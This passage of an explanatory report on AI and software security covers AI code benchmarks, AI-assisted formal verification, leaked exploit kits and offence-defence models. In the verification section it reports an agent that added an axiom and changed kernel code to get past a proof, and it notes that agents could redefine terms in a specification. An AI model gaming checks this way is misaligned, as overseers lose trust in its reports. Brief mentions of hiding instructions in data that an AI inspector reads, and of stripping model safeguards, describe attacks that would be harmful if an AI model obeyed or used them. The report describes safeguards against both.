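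More recent figures also vary. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks, and a scan that found a known type of weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools. The test samples came from tasks designed to test security, whereas most ordinary files handle nothing sensitive, and scanners miss many flaws.

The most thorough test so far is *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed the faulty code behind each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked a model to write a replacement. Each vulnerability gave three tasks, in which the model had to rewrite a single function, a whole file or a larger part of the program, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether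 a known attack still succeeded.

The best of the six models, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in 25.1% of tasks. The researchers reran four of the other models with one extra sentence asking for secure code.

| Model | Code works | Works and resists the attack | The same, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
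| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write code that imports uploaded settings. Its code read the files with a library's default function, which lets the uploaded text create objects inside the program. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Two other models used the library's safe version of that function.

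The models did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts succeeded, and worst where the code had to withhold private data, where one of 144 did. A good programmer checks the length of a name out of habit, but nobody can tell from the code alone which data a reply may reveal. The reminder hardly helped with the privacy flaws.

The benchmark shows that models often repeat human mistakes, but not that three-quarters of AI-written code in general is vulnerable. Every task came from a place where human developers had already made the mistake, so the original human code would score zero. For most tasks, the researchers also preferred cases with long, complicated fixes. The benchmark did not test people on the same tasks, so it does not show that models make more mistakes than people do.

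Some models reproduced the original vulnerable code from memory. They also did no better, and often worse, when filling a gap in an existing program than when writing a larger part from scratch, possibly because the surrounding code led them to repeat the old design. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) similarly warns that new code can be much less secure when the code around it is insecure, so one flaw can lead to similar ones.

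### Patches written by AI

Models have become better at fixing flaws, though the tests are hard to compare. In early 2024 Google reported that its Gemini model had fixed 15% of a set of bugs, mostly memory errors, that Google's own tests had found. In DARPA's 2025 final, the competing systems fixed about 80% of the planted flaws they found. That October, Google DeepMind said that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed every patch.

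These success rates are only as reliable as the tests used to measure them. Wu and colleagues first tried to use an existing collection of vulnerabilities and tests, but many of its tests inspected the text of the source code, so a model could sometimes pass by adding particular comments. The researchers rewrote the tests to run an actual attack.

Even a real attack tests only one case. If an attacker broke into the document server with a 72-byte name, a patch that rejects names of exactly 72 bytes would stop the recorded attack but let a 73-byte name through. People write incomplete patches too, as PHP's developers did in October 2026. So an AI system that writes many patches quickly still needs a person or a good set of tests to check that each one removes the cause.

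### Translating C into Rust

Translating old C code into a memory-safe language would remove a whole class of flaws. The tool C2Rust has translated C into Rust mechanically for years, but it mostly produces Rust marked "unsafe", which keeps the original's memory errors. The document server's C code, for example, holds only the address of the space for a user's name. A safe Rust version must also specify that the space is 64 bytes long and which part of the program will release it. The C code often doesn't include this information, so the translator has to work it out from the rest of the program.

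Language models can make such guesses. In a 2024 study by Hasan Ferit Eniser and colleagues, the best model correctly translated 47% of code samples from real C and Go projects. In February 2026 the Ladybird browser project reported that its founder had used AI tools to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. He directed the work closely and checked that the old and new versions produced identical output.

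At Ladybird's pace, translating a million lines of code would take one person about a year and a half. In December 2025, the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt set a goal of one engineer translating a million lines in a month. Microsoft described this as a research project and said it was not rewriting Windows with AI. DARPA has funded research on automatic translation since 2024.

A faithful translation also keeps every mistake unrelated to memory. The oldest code may benefit least, because it tends to have the fewest flaws left.

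### How a checker makes an unreliable prover useful

Writing proofs suits language models better than ordinary programming does, because a separate program can reject every invalid proof without the user having to read it. Suppose nine in ten of a model's proofs are wrong. Trusting a single unchecked attempt would be foolish, but if the model can try 30 times and a program checks each attempt, the chance that at least one is valid is 96%, assuming the attempts are independent.

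Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it hardly matters if a model invents nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker will reject it, and expected AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream. No such checker exists for a request to "make this program secure", because someone first has to state exactly what "secure" means.

Several groups have tested models on theorems from the seL4 project. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a small model to write a whole proof and explain each step. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li et al., 2026) had a small model suggest one step at a time, while other software repaired faulty suggestions and discarded dead ends.

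In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave whole lemmas, the smaller statements that make up a large proof, to Claude Opus 4.7, working as an ordinary coding agent without special training. Most of the lemmas came from Iris, a widely used library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once.

| Study | Model | Task | Baseline | Result |
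|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A 7-billion-parameter model trained on seL4 proofs | 660 seL4 theorems | 27%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 | 52% |
| He and colleagues | A 7-billion-parameter model plus search tools | About 2,800 seL4 theorems | 40%, by Isabelle's own automatic prover | 78% |
| Kan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4,257 Iris lemmas | None on the same lemmas | 100% |
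| Kan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 318 lemmas about text patterns | About one in eight, by earlier AI provers | 100% |

He and his colleagues also estimate that their system saves experts 71.1% of the effort of writing proofs. They gave the system the opening lines of a finished human proof and measured how many it needed before it could complete the rest. No experts took part. The estimate assumes that an expert would have found the right opening immediately, and it measures effort in lines instead of hours.

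The 71.1% is also hard to reconcile with the other results. A theorem that the system proves alone needs no expert, so if it proves 77.6% of theorems alone, the average saving per theorem should be at least 77.6%. But those proofs make up only 36.2% of the total proof length, because the system succeeded mainly on short ones. Its success rate was about 20% for proofs longer than ten lines.

The Iris result is more impressive because it includes proofs of over 200 lines. Kan and colleagues deleted the human proofs and cut the agent off from the internet. After each failure, their software showed the agent which line had failed and what remained to be proved. Claude proved 79% of the lemmas on the first attempt and never needed more than 28 retries. The whole run took about 380 hours of model time.

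The original Iris proofs are public, so Claude may have seen them during training. But apart from trivial cases, its proofs differed from the published ones. It also proved all 72 lemmas in a set that nobody had yet proved in Lean, although related proofs existed in another language.

People had already done an important part of the work, though, by dividing Iris into the 4,257 statements that Claude received, each provable from the ones before it.

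Other experiments used Dafny and Verus, tools in which an automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reports a benchmark in which models had to write both a program and its proof. They succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Antoneac and colleagues describe a later test of 849 proof tasks from real Verus projects, in which the best combination of model and method solved over 80%.

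In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 complicated published algorithms, many within hours or a few days. They did not time experts on the same algorithms, so the time saved is unknown.

### An operating system proved in 102 days

The best evidence on how much human effort AI-assisted proofs take comes from xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to prove its kernel correct in 102 days. The two researchers typed 6,058 instructions, with a median length of 13 words, and the agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of specifications and proofs. Tools generated another 330,000 lines.

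In some ways their proof covers more than seL4's original one did. It applies to the machine instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and it allows for several processors running at once and for power failures at any moment. They proved, for example, that when a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or a permitted error message. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash it.

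However, the theorem does not guarantee that the system will ever print anything. It also does not rule out information leaks between programs, which the seL4 team did address in later proofs.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| People's time spent on verification | 12 person-years | About 0.6 person-years, if both worked full time |
| Person-years per thousand lines | 1.4 | 0.08 |

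The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents per line of code, and the researchers also rented several computers. At the $250,000 per person-year implied by Klein's figures for seL4, the researchers' time would cost about $140,000, bringing the total to roughly $21 a line. Klein estimated that the seL4 team could verify a similar kernel again for about $230 a line, so the saving is about 90%.

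A flat-rate subscription may also cost less than the computing behind it. The agents processed about 172 billion tokens (short pieces of text) that the system had stored from earlier requests. If these cost 50 cents per million, they alone would add $86,000 and raise the total to about $34 a line, which is still less than a sixth of Klein's estimate.

Another team might not do as well, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich had worked on verified systems for years and started with Iris and a ready-made mathematical description of the processor. They found Claude good at completing proofs once the plan was clear, but poor at choosing the concepts to build a proof around. Several times an agent spent days producing material without getting closer to a result, and the researchers threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal.

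AI agents have also built and verified new software. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with a compiler that turns programs into machine instructions while they run. Claude Opus 5.5 agents, guided by one researcher, wrote all the code and proofs in four weeks. Four weeks of the researcher's time would cost about $19,000 at the same rate. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person directing AI agents in evenings and weekends produced a verified design and sent it to be made into a chip.

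### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Suppose the document server keeps a list of people who can read each document, and its owner wants a function that removes someone from the list. An AI system writes this specification:

*If the name is on the list, the new list is one entry shorter and contains nobody who was not on the old list.*

This specification looks reasonable, and the system proves that its program satisfies it. But the program always deletes the last entry, which the specification allows. When the owner removes Ann from the list "Ann, Ben", Ben loses his access and Ann keeps hers.

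A program that deletes only the first matching name would also pass, and it would seem to work in most tests. But if someone had invited Ben twice, it would leave one of his entries on the list. A better specification requires the new list to contain exactly the old entries that don't match the name. This still doesn't cover a copy of the document that Ben has already opened.

Random tests of the finished program against its specification would not reveal this mistake, because the program satisfies the specification. A better check is to write deliberately wrong programs, such as one that deletes the last entry, and see whether the specification rejects them.

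A theorem can also be true for a trivial reason. Late in the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent whether all the work was finished. It replied that the proof that files survive a crash was incomplete. The theorem assumed that the computer had a fresh copy of the original disk after every restart, so it proved nothing about the files a user had saved. The problem was already described in the project's design document, but the researchers had not read the whole document because it contained so many minor details.

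On another occasion, an agent failed to notice a bug in xv6 that made a proof impossible. The agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Software can detect added axioms. Kan and colleagues blocked new axioms and unfinished proofs, and checked that the agent had not dropped or altered any lemma. Wesselink and colleagues had a person review each specification and then locked it, along with every definition it used. If the definitions were not locked, an agent could change what a specification means without editing its text, for example by redefining "reader".

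Assumptions about hardware need a different kind of check. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their mathematical model of the computer with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. They ran 77 tests and found 35 differences. Many were harmless, but the model had wrongly assumed that the disk carried out requests in order. They corrected the model and repaired the affected proofs. They also found a bug in the official description of the processor.

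Someone still has to read the definitions that give the main theorem its meaning. For xv6, these take up 4,627 lines, not counting the 21,000-line description of the processor. They are far shorter than the 1.6 million lines of proof, but more than two-thirds as long as the kernel's own code.

### Upkeep and the costs that remain

AI seems to help most with repairing proofs after small changes. The xv6 researchers updated the kernel's code 26 times, each time moving instructions and breaking many proofs. For the 25 updates they could measure, the agents took a median of 35 minutes to repair all the broken proofs. The longest repair took 12.2 hours, after a change that also affected a specification. The seL4 team's repairs had taken from just under a week to about a person-year. None of the xv6 updates was clearly as disruptive as the seL4 change that took about a person-year to repair, so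 it is too early to say that AI has solved the problem of repairing proofs after large changes.

Verifying code may also reduce the need to search it for flaws later. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, a Category Labs blog post, reports that proofs about parts of the company's blockchain software exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. The company chose which cases to describe, so the post does not show how often this happens.

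At the xv6 rate, verifying Linux would take about 2,600 person-years instead of 44,000. This again makes the generous assumption that Linux can be divided into thousands of independent kernels. Nobody has shown that agents could find those divisions, and in the xv6 work they did worst at choosing such structures.

Cheaper proofs also do not solve several of the older projects' problems. They would not have made LOCK's evaluation less risky. Faster verification might have brought DEC's kernel to market sooner, but someone would still have had to decide what a secure kernel should allow a network to do before DEC could add the Ethernet support that customers wanted.

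## What happens if top-tier attack and defence become widely available

AI could give many more people the ability to break into well-defended systems, which only a few state services can do now, and the ability to build software that resists such attacks. These abilities may not spread at the same speed. Anyone who obtains a working exploit can copy it in seconds and use it the same day, but formally verified software protects nobody until owners install it in place of the software they run now.

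States have lost control of their attack tools before, so there is some evidence about what happens when such tools spread. The effects of widespread high-assurance engineering are more speculative because it has never been widely adopted.

### The leaked NSA tools

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited the Windows file-sharing flaw that WannaCry later used. According to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*, the agency had found the flaw and used it in its own operations instead of telling Microsoft. The security company Adaptive Security gives the dates of the patch, the leak and WannaCry.

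| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 |
| 27 June | A second program, NotPetya, starts in Ukraine | 105 |

WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries before a researcher found a way to switch it off, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Columbia SIPA (2022) puts the losses at about $4 billion. England's health service had sent its organisations urgent warnings to patch in March and April. Every health service organisation that WannaCry infected was still running unpatched or unsupported Windows, according to The Independent's *Health Department told to 'get its act together'*.

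NotPetya did more damage, although owners had more time to prepare. A White House assessment put the total at more than $10 billion, according to a *Wired* article quoted by Xanni (2018). The shipping company Maersk alone had to spend up to $300 million replacing computers (Fortune, 2018). In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found that the disruption spread to the victims' customers and multiplied the initial fall in profits fourfold.

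NotPetya spread through networks even when most of their computers were patched. It used EternalBlue to take over an unpatched computer, collected passwords from that computer's memory with another tool, Mimikatz, and used those passwords to log in to patched computers. In a network of 100 computers, each with an independent 1% chance of lacking the patch, there is a 63% chance that at least one is unpatched.

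The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry (Reuters' *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible'* (2017)) and Russia's military for NotPetya, which Russia denied. So the worst known damage from the leak came from two states, and Russia already had skilled attackers. The case shows how much harm careless use of a top-tier exploit can do, but it is weaker evidence of what thousands of new owners would do with one.

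### iPhone exploit kits

Criminals have since acquired tools of similar quality for phones. An exploit kit checks which device has opened a web page and runs an exploit that works on it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces one such kit, with 23 iPhone exploits, through three owners in a year. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company was using it against chosen targets. That summer, suspected Russian spies placed it on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals in China were using it on many fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

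Google could not tell how the kit had spread, but suspected "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, links Coruna to Peter Williams, the defence contractor manager who sold exploit components to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* does not name the kit. Smalley also reports that criminals used Coruna to steal from more than 42,000 devices. If the link is right, the $1.3 million Williams received works out to about $31 per device.

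Coruna was already old when the criminals got it. It worked only on iPhones running software from December 2023 or earlier, so anyone who had installed Apple's later updates was safe from it. It also stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode.

A more recent kit, DarkSword, spread while it was still new. Several surveillance companies and suspected state attackers had used it since at least November 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). Its code then leaked onto GitHub. By August 2026, seven or eight independent groups were using it, according to Antipov's *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп хакеров* (2026).

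Criminals now deliver these kits through ordinary advertising. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that used more than 480 web domains to advertise in over 47 countries between May and November. Tapping one of the ads was enough to compromise a vulnerable iPhone. In a separate attack on 16 November, intruders tampered with scripts on the websites of 178 organisations, and some of those scripts ran Coruna and DarkSword.

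Smalley reports that the security company iVerify found about one infection per 1,000 checks by ordinary phone owners. About 75% of all its detections involved criminals using one of the two kits, and the rest involved commercial spyware such as Pegasus. The true rate among all owners could be much lower, because people who suspect a problem are more likely to check their phones and because iVerify sells protection. But the kits clearly passed from spies to thieves within about a year.

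### When both sides search harder

Researchers often ask whether AI will shift the "offence-defence balance". Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that people use the term for several things, including the cost of attacking compared with defending, how difficult attacks are and how much damage they do. These can change in different directions. Stealing from an out-of-date iPhone became much cheaper in 2025, while Apple was making its newest phones harder to attack.

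Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. In their model a system contains N vulnerabilities, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average. If the attacker spends A units and the defender spends D, the attacker can expect to end up with

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

zero-days. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender missed. These are the results for a system with ten flaws.

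| Effort by each side | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attacker and defender both put in more effort, the attacker benefits until each has found half the flaws, and after that the defender benefits. Anderson's calculation with Paddy and Brian follows the same pattern, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found it in ground invasions too. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its troops where the defender has few, but when both are large enough, the defender can hold the whole border.

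The attacker also has to spend more when the defender does. An attacker needs to spend only two units to expect one zero-day against a defender who spends five, but ten against a defender who spends nine.

The basic model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If they use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, because the attacker knows of fewer flaws that the defender has missed. AI might increase this overlap, especially if only a few companies make the best models.

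Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort. They say the same pattern holds if extra effort finds fewer and fewer flaws, but it could then take far longer to reach the point where the defender benefits. IBM's mainframe data suggest that this might be a serious problem.

Their model also leaves out new flaws. Suppose developers add 100 flaws a year, and the defender takes one year on average to find any given flaw while the attacker takes ten. The attacker will find about nine of each year's flaws first. Each stays secret for another year on average before the defender finds it, so the attacker has about nine zero-days at any time. If both sides find flaws ten times faster, the attacker still gets about nine new zero-days a year, but each lasts only about five weeks, so it has about one at a time.

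Faster searching on both sides therefore helps the defender in this example, even though flaws never run out. But the example assumes that every office has the patch as soon as the maker finds the flaw. AI may also lead people to write more software, and Lohn expects defenders to have more products to protect, and more complicated ones.

### A race to the patch

Suppose the document server's maker releases a version with a new flaw on day 0. Attackers can find the flaw themselves or learn about it by studying the patch that fixes it, and they use whichever method gives them an exploit first. Once the patch is out, the number of offices that haven't installed it halves at regular intervals. The table counts an office as exposed if attackers have an exploit and the office hasn't installed the patch. All the numbers are illustrative.

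| | Everyone is slow | Only attackers speed up | The maker speeds up too | Offices speed up too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker finds the flaw | Day 100 | Day 100 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Maker releases the patch | Day 130 | Day 130 | Day 13 | Day 13 |
| Exploit from attackers' own search | Day 400 | Day 40 | Day 40 | Day 40 |
| Exploit from studying the patch | Day 190 | Day 136 | Day 19 | Day 19 |
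| Time for half the offices to install it | 50 days | 50 days | 50 days | 5 days |
| Average exposure per office | 31 days | 162 days | 66 days | 3 days |

The third case is probably the closest to 2026, when AI had helped both sides find flaws faster but many owners still took weeks to install patches. The average office is exposed for twice as long as before AI, even though the maker now works ten times faster. If attackers had an exploit on the day the patch came out, the average exposure would rise only from 66 days to 72. Halving the time offices take to install the patch would bring the average back to 31 days.

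Some offices never install patches. If 8% of offices never do, average exposure in the first year of the last case rises from 3 days to about 31, and those offices account for around nine-tenths of the total. Getting the other offices to patch faster hardly lowers the average.

### Whether defenders win in the end

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". Their main precedent is fuzzing. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but services such as OSS-Fuzz now use them to protect widely used software.

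The comparison with fuzzers may be too optimistic, because a fuzzer only finds a crash, and an attacker then needs considerable skill to turn it into an exploit. A model can do both. Starting from public information about known flaws, Mythos Preview built one working Linux exploit in under a day, for less than $2,000. Partly for this reason, Carlini and colleagues advise owners to turn on automatic updates wherever they can, and makers to stop holding most fixes for the next scheduled release.

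A better argument for their view is that makers can search new code before they release it. A flaw they remove then never exposes anyone, however fast attackers are. Only makers have this advantage, and it could become very large if searching is cheap enough to do after every change.

The defenders' advantage does little for software already in use. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), Bruce Schneier argues that the future favours defenders for new software, but he is less confident about older programs. He doubts that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because repairs require a broader understanding of the system. If AI could write reliable patches and test them on a simulated copy of each customer's system, he thinks defenders would have the advantage. Otherwise, attackers will still be able to attack before customers install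 the patch.

Schneier suggests using an AI system to inspect the data sent to old devices that nobody can patch, and to block attacks. This could help a hospital that cannot update its scanners, but the AI system would itself need protection, because an attacker may be able to hide instructions to it in the data it inspects. Schneier is unsure whether anyone will ever fully solve that problem.

He also imagines networks in which AI agents find and repair flaws in all the software an organisation runs, without waiting for the software's makers. Software licences would have to change, since makers now control when patches come out. An agent that can change every program on a network would also be very valuable to an intruder.

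### If only one side's tools spread

If attack tools spread but defensive tools don't, many crimes that used to lose money would become profitable. In the earlier example of dogs' names, each dollar an attacker spent brought in 20 cents. If AI cuts the cost of learning a name from a dollar to ten cents, each dollar brings in $2, so the attack becomes profitable even though accounts are no less secure than before.

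In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) think this is the main danger for "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software and have few security staff. They argue that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected these organisations until now. They report that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Such companies tend to invest in security after a successful attack, so Murphy and Stone expect many to improve only after serious damage.

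Top-tier attackers have more than exploits, though. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel had used to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges. It exploited four zero-days in Windows, but its makers also needed detailed knowledge of the centrifuges and a way onto a network with no internet connection. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. AI might supply the zero-days and perhaps some engineering knowledge, but a small gang would still struggle to get a human agent inside the plant.

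High-assurance engineering could spread without top-tier attack if proofs became cheap and companies managed to keep the best attack models from circulating. A careful software maker could then more easily show buyers the quality of its work. A buyer of the document server could run the proof checker herself instead of trusting an advertisement or a laboratory paid by the maker. She would still have to judge whether the specification covered what she needed, but independent experts could check one specification on behalf of many buyers.

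The change to verified software would be slow. If owners replaced a tenth of their remaining old software each year, nearly half of the original software would still be running after seven years.

Some people argue that AI will make it possible to formally verify all software, which could end much of today's intrusion. Murphy and Stone accept that this may happen at some well-equipped companies, but think it has little to do with how most companies operate. Attackers can also still exploit specifications, hardware and people even when software has been proven correct.

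These objections show that intrusion would continue, but proofs could still make a substantial difference. One exploit can work against a million identical phones, whereas a spy has to bribe employees one at a time. Verified software would therefore help most against mass attacks like WannaCry and least against an agency that badly wants one organisation's secrets. Deception scales more easily than bribery because AI can write a million convincing messages cheaply, though hardware keys would defeat many of them.

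If top-tier attack and defence both become widely available, the gap in security between organisations could grow much larger. In the earlier example of an organisation with 50 exposed products, suppose AI raises the attacker's chance against each one from 5% to 10%. The chance of at least one success rises from 92% to 99.5%. If the organisation rebuilds its systems so that only three products are exposed, the chance falls to 27%, even if those three are no more secure than before. An organisation that can afford to rebuild may end up safer than it is today, while one that cannot will be easier to attack.

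### Holding back the strongest models

AI companies can try to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. On 6 October it opened a larger programme with three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Security professionals who qualify can use Anthropic's best models with fewer of the filters that block requests about attacking software.

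A head start can help defenders a great deal. In the second case of the race, attackers have fast tools from day 0, and the average office is exposed for 162 days. If attackers get those tools six months later, the average falls to about 33 days, because by then the maker has released the patch and more than half the offices have installed it.

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how they use it. Almost seven months after the announcement, open-source maintainers had not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Defenders would have gained more from the head start if more people had been available to check reports and write patches.

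Filters are also hard to design because a maintainer and a thief may both ask a model to find flaws in the same program. The company has to judge who is asking, which favours large firms with security departments over volunteers with no credentials. Trailing-edge organisations may not apply for access at all.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how long companies can control access to top-tier attack skills. Users can remove a model's safeguards and run it privately, where the company that made it cannot watch for misuse. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. The gap was still a matter of months in late 2026. Such estimates compare the general ability of public models, so open-weight models could take longer to match attack skills that a company has kept private. Anthropic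 warned in April that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

Restricting access therefore helps protect systems that their owners can repair within months, such as browsers and cloud services. It does much less for a power station that installs patches once a year.

### Who gains and who loses

Small states could gain in both attack and defence. A government that cannot pay $20 million for a phone exploit might use AI to find one, though it would still have fewer agents and less intercepted traffic than a large state. It could also run verified software that a richer country or company had paid for, since a proof costs no more when more people use the program. This would make its communications harder for the major intelligence services to read, but it would still depend on foreign processors, which it could not easily check.

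The largest intelligence services have the most to lose from better defences. An agency with 50 working exploits has to replace about seven a year if the flaws they use stay secret for an average of 6.9 years. If AI searches cut that average to one year, it has to replace 50 a year. AI would help it find replacements, but only if enough flaws remained. These services would probably rely more on human agents, suppliers and hardware, where they have a greater advantage over small states.

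Police have similar problems with fewer alternatives. Forces in many countries use exploits to read suspects' phones, and well-built phones would make this harder. Governments might respond by requiring makers to build in access for police. That access would be part of the phone's specification, so a phone could be proven to meet its specification and still let in anyone who stole the police's key. Attackers could also become harder to catch. According to Murphy and Stone, investigators often identify them by their habits, such as how they write exploits or reuse old code. An attacker who leaves that work to AI may not reveal those habits.

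Criminals gain most in the near future, when their tools are improving faster than their victims' defences. If verified software becomes common, gangs that depend on mass exploits will lose that source of income, and the gangs that remain will probably rely more on fraud.

Small firms are poorly equipped to defend themselves, but they can get protection by moving their email and files to a large cloud service. They are then exposed to the provider's failures, such as the theft of Microsoft's key. If most small firms choose the same few providers, a top-tier attacker will have even more reason to break into one of them.

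If top-tier attacks become widely available, the companies that own the strongest AI models will find their weights harder to protect just as those weights become more valuable to steal. These companies have the unusual advantage of being able to test their defences with models that outsiders do not have yet. If someone steals the weights, that head start ends for the companies and for every other defender relying on it.
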